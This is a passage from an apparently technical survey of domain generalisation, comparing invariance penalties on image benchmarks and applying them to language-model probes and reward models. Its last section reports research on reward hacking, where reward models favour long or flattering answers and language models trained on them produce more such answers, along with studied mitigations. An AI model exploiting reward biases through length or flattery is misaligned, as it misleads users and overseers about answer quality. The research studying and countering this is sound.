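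Hemati and colleagues object that test-domain selection favours methods with more settings and training tricks, because these offer more chances to fit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses training-domain selection to prevent test-data leakage, but questions whether it is the best way to select a model.

The objection is serious for small gains. Suppose 20 runs differ only in their random seed, and their test accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.25 points. The best run will on average be about 4.2 points above the mean, which is more than many reported differences between methods. A method whose results vary more will gain more from picking the best run.

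The argument from realism supports using a small labelled sample from the test environment to detect large failures, such as a model relying on colour, but not to fine-tune λ. With 20 labelled examples, the shape rule would get about 15 right and the colour rule about 2. But detecting a one-point difference between two models that are about 70% accurate would take roughly 17,000 labelled examples if the models' errors were independent.

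### Selecting without test data

A third rule in DomainBed, *leave-one-domain-out* selection, simulates testing in a new environment. For each setting, it trains one model per training environment, with that environment held out, and averages the models' accuracies on their held-out environments. It then trains a model with the best setting on all the training environments. The rule assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one larger population.

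Leaving out one environment for validation cannot help in the two-feature example. With A or B left out, only one environment remains for training, so a penalty has nothing to compare. A colour rule learned from A is 80% accurate on B, and one learned from B is 90% accurate on A, so the colour rule still beats the shape rule. With a third environment where colour was 60% accurate, the colour rule would average 77% but fall to 60% in its worst environment. Selecting by worst-environment accuracy would then choose the shape rule, but selecting by average accuracy would still choose the colour rule.

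Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested rules of this kind with ordinary training and no invariance penalty. The first rule gave equal weight to the average and the worst accuracy on left-out environments. Compared with pooled validation, it lowered test accuracy by 0.1 points on PACS, which could be noise, and by 0.3 points on product reviews, where the 95% interval excluded zero. It also tripled the number of training runs in the search.

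Zaveri then designed a second rule using the test results of two datasets, and fixed it before trying it on two others. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy, then chose the one with the highest value of average accuracy on left-out environments minus the standard deviation across them. Over 14 test environments, the average gain was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. Accuracy rose in five environments and fell in nine, although the chosen setting had the better score on the training environments in all 14.

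One possible reason is that each trial model trains on one fewer environment than the final model, so the best setting for the trials may not be best for the final run. Random variation also matters, since the median standard deviation of test accuracy between seeds was 2.25 points for the settings tested on TerraIncognita. These experiments give no reason to abandon pooled validation on ordinary image benchmarks, but they did not test a reversed correlation like the one in Colored MNIST.

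Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied how to choose a checkpoint from a single run. They shortlisted the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, then picked one by its log-loss and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. They applied this rule to ERM, GroupDRO, CORAL, IRM and V-REx.

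On 360 runs with OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, Liu and colleagues' rule improved the predicted probabilities at test. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, but the interval included zero. Of all 540 runs, including the PACS runs used to develop the rule, 14% lost at least one point of accuracy. In a separate test on OfficeHome, averaging the weights of many checkpoints gave 62.6% accuracy, and the rule gave 61.0%.

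The accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected models on OfficeHome by calibration alone, they picked the untrained network about 95% of the time, with a test accuracy of 2–3%. A network that gives each of the 65 classes a probability near 1/65 is well calibrated but useless as a classifier. Choosing the model with the lowest invariance penalty carries the same risk.

In the two-feature example, a limit of 0.5 points is too tight. The best colour-only predictor is 85% confident but right 90% of the time in A and 80% in B, while the best shape-only predictor is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both. Shape is therefore better calibrated within each environment, but it is 10 points less accurate in training, so the limit excludes it. A limit between 10 and 35 points would admit shape and exclude constant guessing. The ranking would also have to leave out log-loss,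 which is lower for colour. The training data can't show whether a 10-point loss is worth accepting, so the user has to decide that from knowledge of what colour is and whether its link to the label could change.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on training environments can always find the most accurate model. If two checkpoints disagree about some input, the test environment could consist entirely of that input, and its label could match either checkpoint's prediction.

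Someone who suspects that a particular feature is spurious can build the missing validation environment. For Colored MNIST, they can colour the held-out digits at random, which keeps the shape rule's accuracy at 75% and lowers the colour rule's to 50%. Removing the colour would not work, because networks trained with ERM also do well on grey digits.

If nobody can name the suspect feature, another option is to choose λ on a related dataset whose test environment is available. Krueger and colleagues did this in their reinforcement-learning experiments, tuning λ on one simulated control task and testing on two others. How useful the chosen λ is on the new dataset depends on how similar the two datasets' shifts are.

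## Judging the methods on benchmarks

Scores from different papers are hard to compare when each group chooses its own network, settings and selection rule, so benchmarks fix these choices. Most of the evidence on these penalties comes from DomainBed, WILDS and OoD-Bench. Most of the scores date from 2020 to 2022, so they were measured on an earlier generation of models.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed with nine methods and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain handwritten digits. The others are PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles.

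Each test holds out one environment and trains on the rest. Every method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out environment, and the selection rule picks one of the 20 resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure twice more with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the standard errors include random variation from both the search and training. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

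The budget allows each method the same number of settings, but computing time differs between methods. Ramé and colleagues estimate that Fish's training time is ERM's multiplied by the number of training environments. With three environments, 20 trials of Fish would then take about as long as 60 trials of ERM.

In the first result, carefully tuned ERM beat every published score the benchmark's creators had found. It averaged 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier methods. The creators attributed this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation, better tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. They noted that it did not refute the earlier papers, because the specialised methods might benefit from the same improvements.

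They then gave all nine methods those improvements, and the specialised methods' advantage almost disappeared. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. The largest lead was 0.9 points, for MMD with leave-one-domain-out selection, and it came entirely from Colored MNIST, where MMD scored 42.6% and ERM 34.2%. MMD's average on the other six datasets was slightly lower than ERM's.

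ERM in DomainBed gets some invariance from data augmentation. On most datasets, training randomly crops and flips the images, shifts their colours and turns 10% of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since training a network often on grey images can make it rely less on colour. They used no augmentation on the digit datasets, where rotating or recolouring the images would have supplied the invariance being tested.

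### The penalties on DomainBed

V-REx, Fish and Fishr were added to the comparison later. The table shows average accuracies from Ramé and colleagues, and averages without Colored MNIST, calculated from their scores on each of the other six datasets.

| Method | Test-domain selection, all seven | Without Colored MNIST | Training-domain selection, all seven | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
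| ERM | 68.7% | 70.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.9% | 67.5% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 69.2% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| V-REx | 68.2% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| Fish | 69.1% | 70.3% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 71.1% | 67.1% | 69.7% |

With test-domain selection, Fishr led ERM by 2.1 points, but three quarters of that lead came from Colored MNIST. Without Colored MNIST, Fishr was 0.6 points ahead of ERM and 0.1 ahead of CORAL. With training-domain selection, CORAL came first. CORAL cannot detect a spurious feature like colour in the two-feature example, so its good results suggest that most of these datasets don't test whether a method can detect such features.

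Ramé and colleagues stress that Fishr was the only method to beat ERM on all five datasets of real images. This is true of their results with test-domain selection, but CORAL beat ERM on four of the five and trailed it by 0.2 points on TerraIncognita. Fishr's clearest gain was on OfficeHome, where it scored 68.2% against ERM's 66.4%. On PACS it led ERM by 0.2 points, which is within the standard error, and the two tied there with training-domain selection.

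MMD and V-REx have low averages mainly because of DomainNet, where some of their runs failed. With test-domain selection, MMD averaged 70.8%, V-REx 70.6% and ERM 70.9% across VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. A user who noticed a failed run and repeated it would therefore have got about the same accuracy from all three methods.

MMD averaged 63.3% on Colored MNIST, compared with 57.8% for ERM. The gain came entirely from the environment with reversed colours, as MMD was less accurate than ERM in the other two. But MMD scored only 50.6% in the reversed environment, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Test-domain selection probably picked networks that had collapsed, because guessing scores higher than following a reversed colour. V-REx and Fishr did better than guessing in that environment, but remained far below the 75% that a model can reach using shape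 alone.

Small leads also depend on which ERM result a paper uses. In Shi and colleagues' table, with training-domain selection, ERM averaged 67.0%, Fish 67.1% and CORAL 67.2%. Ramé and colleagues' table has the same Fish score for each dataset, but ERM's average is 66.6%, so Fish's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.5 points. ERM's score on OfficeHome also varies within Shi and colleagues' paper, from 67.5% in the main comparison to 66.5% in the control with random batches.

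Published averages for ERM with a ResNet-50 over the five datasets of real images include 63.3%, 63.8% and 64.2%. This 0.9-point range is larger than many of the gains papers report for new penalties. A convincing comparison therefore needs new runs of ERM alongside the new method, with the same code and number of trials.

### WILDS

The shifts in DomainBed are mostly changes of drawing style or data source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects shifts that arise in applications, such as tumour images from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras and satellite images from different years. On every dataset, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like their training data. Its 2020 preprint introduced standard data splits, default models and a public leaderboard.

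Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of the datasets, using the benchmark's networks, settings and selection rule. Higher values are better for every measure in the table.

| Dataset | Environments | Measure | ERM | CORAL | GroupDRO | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 23 countries | Correlation with true wealth | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | Average accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
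| FMoW | 16 years in 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 32.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments | 8 demographic groups | Accuracy on the worst group (%) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| iWildCam | 324 camera locations | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Amazon | 7,676 reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.3 |

Fish's largest gain was on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. Its worst-group accuracy was 16.8 points higher than ERM's, but ERM is not designed to protect the worst group. Reweighting the examples reached 66.2%, and GroupDRO, which is designed for this problem, reached 69.1%, 3.7 points below Fish. The test groups in CivilComments also occur in the training data, so it measures how much accuracy varies across known groups, while the other five datasets have test environments that are absent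 from training.

Fish did poorly on iWildCam, with a macro F1 of 22.0, compared with 32.8 for CORAL, 31.0 for ERM and 25.1 for Shi and colleagues' own rerun of ERM. Macro F1 averages a score for each species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that Fish performed at a "similar level" to the best method on this dataset. That description is reasonable for Amazon, where the gap is half a point, but not for iWildCam, where Fish's score is about two thirds of the best one.

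Domain generalisation methods may struggle when there are very many environments, as in iWildCam and Amazon. In theory, more environments should make spurious features easier to identify, but the theory usually assumes plenty of data from each one. iWildCam has only about 440 training images per camera location on average, and Amazon has about 130 reviews per reviewer. Different cameras also photograph different animals, which causes label shift. Still, CORAL's narrow win on iWildCam shows that at least one penalty can still work with hundreds of environments.

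The smaller gains may be noise. On Camelyon17, Fish led ERM by 4.4 points, but ERM's results had a spread of 6.4 points over ten runs, and 12.1 points when Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their table lists a spread of zero for Fish on four datasets, which is implausible for three separate training runs. On one of those datasets, FMoW, their control experiment with random batches gives Fish a spread of 0.6 points.

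### OoD-Bench

Ye and colleagues asked whether different methods suit different kinds of shift, which DomainBed's averages could hide. They tested ERM and 15 other methods on two groups of datasets. PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles in varying contexts) and a modified CelebA (celebrity faces) have mainly correlation shift. They used a ResNet-18 for the photographs because they expected methods to differ more on a smaller network.

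On each dataset, a method gets +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if below, and 0 if within. Adding these up gives one score for each kind of shift.

| Method | Diversity score | Average accuracy, diversity shift | Correlation score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
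| CORAL | 0 | 69.5% | −1 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |
| IGA | 0 | 70.2% | −1 | 29.7% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| V-REx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |

No method had a positive score for both kinds of shift. MMD did well on diversity shift and badly on correlation shift, while V-REx did the opposite, as expected from the two-feature example. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test methods on both kinds of shift and examine the shift in their data before choosing a method.

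The accuracies support this pattern less well than the scores do. MMD's +2 comes from gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points on three datasets and a loss of 4.3 points on TerraIncognita. Its average accuracy on diversity shift was lower than ERM's. V-REx's +1 comes from Colored MNIST alone, since its results on CelebA and NICO were within ERM's error bars. MMD's 50.7% on Colored MNIST is again close to guessing.

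Across all 15 methods, the correlation between scores on the two kinds of shift is only about −0.1, so a good score on one is a poor predictor of the score on the other. AND-mask, though, scored −2 on both.

The selection rule also differed between the two groups of datasets. Ye and colleagues used training-domain selection for three of the four diversity datasets, and test-domain selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA. They had a good reason, because training-domain selection would favour models that follow colour. But some of the difference in results between the two groups could come from the selection rule rather than from the shift.

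In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues measured the MMD between training and test images in versions of Colored MNIST with known shifts. When the link between colour and label reversed, the MMD was 0.01, although their estimate of correlation shift was 0.67. When they turned the test digits blue instead, the MMD rose to 1.00 and their estimate of diversity shift to 0.93. MMD therefore detected almost none of the correlation shift. This evidence about MMD is cleaner because the experiment compared raw distributions, with no network to train and no settings to choose.

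No method beat ERM by a large margin on CelebA or NICO, not even IRM, which had the best score on Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues therefore consider the methods of the time still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations. Their distinction between shifts has lasted better than the rankings, and Dimitriadis and colleagues still used it in 2026. They describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not.

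### Where the errors come from

A low test accuracy doesn't show which part of a model failed. The features may have lost the information needed in the new environment, or the classifier may be using good features badly. Galstyan separates these cases by comparing four error rates:

1. The trained model's error on the training environments.
2. The lowest test error possible with a new classifier on the same features, fitted to the test environment alone.
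3. The test error of a new classifier fitted to the training and test environments together.
4. The trained model's actual test error.

The first error rate measures underfitting. The increase from each error rate to the next measures a different failure: features that don't separate the test classes, features that no single classifier can use in every environment, and a poor choice of classifier. Measuring these failures requires labels from the unseen environment, so the method is for diagnosis, not training.

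In the two-feature example, a model that keeps only colour and a model that keeps both features but predicts from colour are both wrong 90% of the time at test, but for different reasons.

| Error rate | Colour only | Both features, trained with ERM | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, training environments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| New classifier fitted to the test environment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
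| New classifier fitted to all environments | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trained model, test environment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

No classifier works in all three environments using colour alone, so the model needs different features. When it has both colour and shape, a suitable classifier exists, but ERM did not find it. A penalty that removes shape, as CORAL can, would leave the model with only colour and therefore no suitable classifier.

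Galstyan measured invariance similarly, by training another classifier to identify the environment from the features. The further its accuracy is above chance, the more distinguishable the environments are. For the colour feature, accuracy is no better than chance, even with the test environment included, but within each label it is 0.27 above chance. Low distinguishability is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless it also holds within each class.

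The experiments used a version of Colored MNIST with five environments, each with its own colour for every digit. The error on unseen environments was usually above 80%. The features still separated the digits within each environment, so either no classifier common to all the environments existed or training had not found it.

One penalty that worked used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of how strongly the features depend on the environment. At the right strength, it made the features invariant on unseen environments too, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as in training. At higher strengths, the representation collapsed. Most algorithms in the comparison, including CORAL and IRM, did not achieve the same result. Some of the same researchers had invented the method that used the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion.

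On Camelyon17, the largest source of error was usually the features, which separated tumour from healthy tissue less well for unseen hospitals. Environments became harder to distinguish during training even with ERM, and the features for unseen hospitals then became less reliable. But invariance did not correlate with test error, so these results do not prove that invariance made the features less reliable.

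Galstyan then froze the features of a ResNet-50 that had been pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only a classifier on top. With ERM, the test error fell to 7.0%, from 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. The network and the pre-training also changed, so freezing may not have caused the drop. On the same frozen features, IRM had an error of 8.1% and the best classifier fitted to all the hospitals had an error of 6.2%, so a better classifier could have improved only slightly on ERM.

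Choosing models was also difficult on Camelyon17. The benchmark provides a separate hospital for validation, but accuracy there was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the test hospital. On the modified Colored MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 for DANN to 0.98 for the successful penalty. Validating on an environment held out from training therefore does not guarantee a reliable choice of model.

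### How much pre-training explains

The results on Camelyon17 show how much a network's initial weights matter. ERM reached 70.3% in the comparison with Fish and 71.3% in Galstyan's test from random weights. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet, it reached 93.0% on frozen features and 94.7% in OoD-Bench. The studies differ in other ways too, but this difference of more than 20 points is much larger than the gap between penalties. In OoD-Bench, MMD, CORAL, IRM and V-REx all scored within 0.6 points of ERM on this dataset.

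The test environment is left out of fine-tuning, but the network may have learned from similar images during pre-training. In DomainBed's early results for PACS, ERM was 97.8% accurate when the test environment was photographs, 79.1% when it was sketches and 78.0% when it was cartoons. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, which may explain part of the gap, although photographs may simply be easier to classify. NICO's classes largely overlap with ImageNet's, so Ye and colleagues trained on NICO without pre-training.

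The concern is greater for models trained on web images, which may already have seen the test domain's style. PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet were all public by 2019, before CLIP's release, so its 400 million training images could include some of their pictures. Even without exact copies, other cartoons and sketches of dogs would make the "new" style familiar. Teterwak and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since MIRO, which keeps features close to a pre-trained model, did far better on images that CLIP already matched well to their labels.

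More recent comparisons still show gains for some penalties, but the gains are usually small. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests with a small vision transformer, Fishr beat ERM by 0.7 points, excluding Colored MNIST. In 2026, Han and colleagues reported that DSP-Reg beat ERM by 3.4 points on the five datasets of real images. That lead would be 2.5 points if they had used the ERM average from the MIRO experiments.

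For models as large as CLIP, MIRO gives the clearest gains. It helps largely by preventing damage from fine-tuning and does not match environments. Its gains are therefore evidence for penalties like LDIFS, but they do not show whether matching features, losses or gradients across environments helps a model of this size.

### Whether the datasets test invariance

A method that removes spurious features can improve accuracy only if those features cause errors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that, in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. To classify the sketch, the network has to recognise unfamiliar lines and textures, and a penalty on differences in risk does not provide examples of them.

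Under training-domain selection, nearly every method gets about the same score on Colored MNIST, the one dataset built around a reversed correlation, so it hardly affects the ranking. Rotated MNIST also has little effect, since every method scores between 97.4% and 98.2%. Including these two datasets in the seven-dataset average therefore makes the differences between methods smaller than they would be on the other five alone.

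Galstyan is more critical still, describing four of DomainBed's datasets as simple unions of unrelated collections with similar labels, and considers only TerraIncognita realistic. TerraIncognita's label frequencies differ considerably between environments, so a penalty that matches features without using labels may fail because of this label shift, even if it handles the change of background well.

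*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced DomainBed, questions whether its datasets reflect practical needs. Someone who needs to classify cartoons could label a small set of them instead of hoping that a model trained on photographs will work. The paper suggests medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more useful tests. It also asks how anyone could establish the highest accuracy possible without data from the new environment. If that limit is unknown, a tie with ERM could mean either that every method has failed or that there was little left to gain.

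One easy check is to shuffle the environment labels and retrain. If a penalty still improves accuracy, the gain does not come from differences between the real environments. Shi and colleagues ran such a check for Fish using random batches, and the real grouping mattered on OfficeHome but not on VLCS.

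## Using the penalties on language models

Image benchmarks usually come divided into environments, because each photograph has a known source, such as a camera or hospital. Researchers can divide text in many ways, and their choice determines what a penalty can detect.

### What counts as an environment

Prompt style can serve as the environment, since the same request can be a plain question or part of a role-play. The environment can also be the dataset a sentence came from, the group of people it describes, or the format of the question. For data in which people compare two answers, the environment could be the annotator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that preferences vary with annotators' culture, expertise and amount of context.

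These choices make different assumptions. A request for help with fraud is harmful in any prompt style, so it makes sense to look for a measure of harm that works across prompt styles. But two annotators may want different things. If one prefers blunt answers and the other gentle ones, a model of their preferences that is invariant across annotators has to ignore tone, although tone matters to both.

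### Splitting a concept direction

*Do You CARE to Generalize?*, a 2026 study by Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, applies the penalties to a language model's *activations*, the vectors it computes while processing a text. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Researchers find a direction for toxicity by fitting a linear probe to the activations for toxic and harmless statements.

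A direction learned in one context often fails in another. CARE, the method in the study, therefore learns a shared direction $w_0$ and an additional direction $w_z$ for each environment $z$. It removes the part of $w_z$ that is parallel to $w_0$, which leaves a residual $w_z^\perp$ at right angles to it, and scales both to length 1. For an activation vector $h$, this gives two scores:

$$s=w_0\cdot h+b_s,\qquad c=w_0\cdot h+w_z^\perp\cdot h+b_c .$$

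The shared score $s$ works in any environment. The combined score $c$ also uses the residual, so the user has to know which environment the text belongs to.

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined score, plus an optional loss that trains each residual to predict the label by itself. A third term penalises differences between environments in the shared score. This term can be the V-REx variance, the IRMv1 slope penalty, or the gap between the worst environment's loss and the average loss. Karlekar and colleagues name the gap penalty after GroupDRO, but the original GroupDRO minimises a reweighted loss. With two environments, the gap equals the standard deviation of the losses, which Xie and colleagues proposed as a variant of the V-REx penalty.

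### When style stops predicting the label

The main test used three concepts: whether a subject is singular or plural, whether a prompt is harmful, and whether a statement is toxic. For the harmfulness task, the environments were direct requests and "adversarial" ones that use role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation. In training, 95% of the harmless prompts were direct and 95% of the harmful ones were adversarial. The test sets kept this link, removed it or reversed it. The grammar task used simple and complex sentences in the same way.

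The table gives the accuracy of the probes. The plain probe is a logistic regression on the pooled data, and the next three each learn one direction with an invariance method.

| Task and model | Style matches label at test | Plain | V-REx | IRM | GroupDRO | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B | 95% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
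| | 50% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 86.8% | 70.4% |
| | 5% | 46.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 47.1% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Grammar, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 95% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| | 50% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| | 5% | 19.2% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Grammar, Ministral-3B | 5% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 10) | 5% | 33.6% | 33.2% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 44.5% | 42.0% |

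The single-direction penalties barely improved on the plain probe because the spurious feature is equally accurate in both environments. The rule "adversarial means harmful" is wrong for 5% of direct prompts and 5% of adversarial ones, so its risk is the same in both and its V-REx penalty is zero. The best logistic weight on style is also the same in both, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero too. The spurious feature here is the environment itself, unlike colour in the two-feature example, which was more accurate in A than in B. Class-conditional matching would detect this feature, because harmless prompts in the two environments have completely different styles.

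CARE's shared direction did far better but still scored below 50% on Qwen. The combined score was less reliable. It reached 6.1% on Ministral, about what a probe would get by following sentence complexity alone, so the residuals probably encoded that feature.

The source of the gain is less clear. The invariance penalties can't explain the result on Gemma, because the version of CARE selected by validation for that model had no penalty. Environment labels do not seem to be essential either. In a separate experiment on the grammar task, Karlekar and colleagues flipped a growing share of the environment labels at random and retrained. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information, yet the shared direction was still 75.0% accurate on Ministral's reversed test and 88.0% on GPT-2's, compared with 77.6% and 83.5% with correct labels. Karlekar and colleagues present this as robustness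 to noisy labels, but it also serves as a shuffled-environment control. On these two models, the gain over a plain probe remained after the labels were shuffled.

Early stopping may be part of the explanation. Every method stopped training according to accuracy on validation data that kept the 95% link, so a probe that had learned to use style already scored about 95%. On GPT-2, the plain probe reached only 93.2% on the matched test while CARE reached 99.4%, which suggests that the plain probe stopped before learning much about grammar. Oddly, the settings for GPT-2's layer 11 give the combined loss a weight of zero, so nothing in the published objective directly trains the shared direction to predict the label, yet it was 82.6% accurate on the reversed test.

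The shared direction was 84.5% accurate with no penalty, about 88% with V-REx, 89% with the worst-environment gap and 71% with IRM, averaged over ten combinations of task, model and layer. These averages appear to come from validation data, where a probe that follows style also scores well. They show that the penalties changed the shared direction, but not whether it became more robust.

For toxicity, the environments were the groups the statements described. About 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people, and the rest were about seven other groups. When all eight groups were equally common in the test data, V-REx raised accuracy on Ministral from 74.1% to 77.3%, and CARE's shared direction reached 83.1%. On layer 11 of GPT-2, V-REx lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 58.3%, while CARE reached 70.2%. The shared direction also had the best average accuracy on five groups that were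 not in the training data, in all three combinations of model and layer.

A further test used 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset not used in training. On Gemma, CARE's shared direction identified harmful prompts with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for V-REx and 65.7% for the plain probe. On Qwen, it beat the next-best method by only 3 to 4 points.

### When one direction is not enough

Karlekar and colleagues also argue that a single invariant direction can discard real information about a concept. Suppose toxicity raises some activation by 1 in statements about one group and lowers it by 1 in statements about another. A positive weight on that activation helps a probe detect toxicity in statements about the first group but hurts it on statements about the second. If both groups are equally common, the best single weight is zero, which is also perfectly invariant. The probe then ignores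 a signal that two probes with opposite weights would use to identify toxicity in statements about both groups.

Nobody knows the true structure of toxicity in a model's activations, so the study tested this argument on partly artificial data. It used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added a concept with a known structure. The table gives accuracy after the link between environment and label was reversed. The two-stage probe first fits a direction to the pooled data, then fits a correction for each environment.

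| How the environments encode the concept | Plain probe | V-REx | Two-stage probe | CARE with V-REx, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same way | 99.7% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 99.7% |
| Partly the same way | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Partly the same, with a conflicting part | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| In conflicting ways | 54.1% | 57.7% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

When the encodings conflicted, no single-direction method exceeded 57.7%, and IRM scored 36.3%. The two-stage probe got most of the improvement without any invariance penalty, so having a separate direction for each environment mattered most.

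This supports the logic of the argument but does not establish how often real concepts behave this way. The study offers a way to check by giving each example the residual from the wrong environment. If accuracy hardly changes, the shared direction carries the concept, whereas a sharp fall means the residuals carry information that a single direction would lose. An environment absent from training has no residual, so a concept with no shared encoding still cannot be recovered there.

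### Penalties in reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the usual loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

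A reward model can learn that people tend to choose long or flattering answers, and the language model will then produce more of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.488 between an ordinary reward model's scores and answer length, using pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use the unwanted attribute to define the groups that a penalty compares. They sort answers into bins, for instance by length, and add the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins:

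$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)).$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. One version compares the scores of all answers across bins. The other, class-conditional matching, compares chosen answers with chosen and rejected with rejected.

One test for flattery added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Matching all answers with the phrase to all answers without it would penalise even a perfect reward model, because the answers with the phrase are better on average. Matching separately within the chosen and rejected answers would avoid this, so in theory it is the better choice here.

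| Test | Measure | Standard reward model | Matching overall | Matching within chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering phrase | Prompts where all 50 answers used it | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Yelp reviews that mention price | Bias (0 is best) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| IMDB reviews that mention music | Bias (0 is best) | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews that mention music | Accuracy | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |
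| Decisions about people | Discrimination score (0 is best) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

These results describe language models after training with each reward model. The flattery result fits the theory, but the user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the test measured how often the model used a phrase, not whether it would agree with a mistake. On the film reviews, matching within chosen and rejected answers reduced bias but also greatly reduced accuracy. For discrimination, overall matching did better. No single constraint suited every attribute, as with the earlier causal rules.

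*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) addresses several attributes at once. Its method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary directly, and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as flattery. It penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute within a batch. It also uses a kernel to compare the attributes of the two answers in a pair, and requires a larger gap in score when the attributes are similar. The weight on this kernel term never exceeds 0.1, so the term changes the required gap by at most 0.1.

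PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier method tested. On RM-Bench, a harder test, it averaged 71.0% against 70.1%. Ye, Zheng and Zhang report correlations near zero between its scores and an answer's length, tone and flattery. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, while another model of similar size reached 53.0%. Its higher average came from the easier parts, so the benchmark gives little evidence that removing the correlations helped where style was misleading.

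Removing every correlation between reward scores and an answer's attributes can also remove useful information. If thorough answers are both better and longer, a good reward model's scores should correlate with length. One of the attributes PRISM extracts is helpfulness, which should raise the score.

These methods can only correct for attributes that someone has named. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure towards other biases. It also notes that a length penalty can shorten answers without removing the reward's dependence on length. In 11 of 12 settings with such a penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the reward implied by the trained model.

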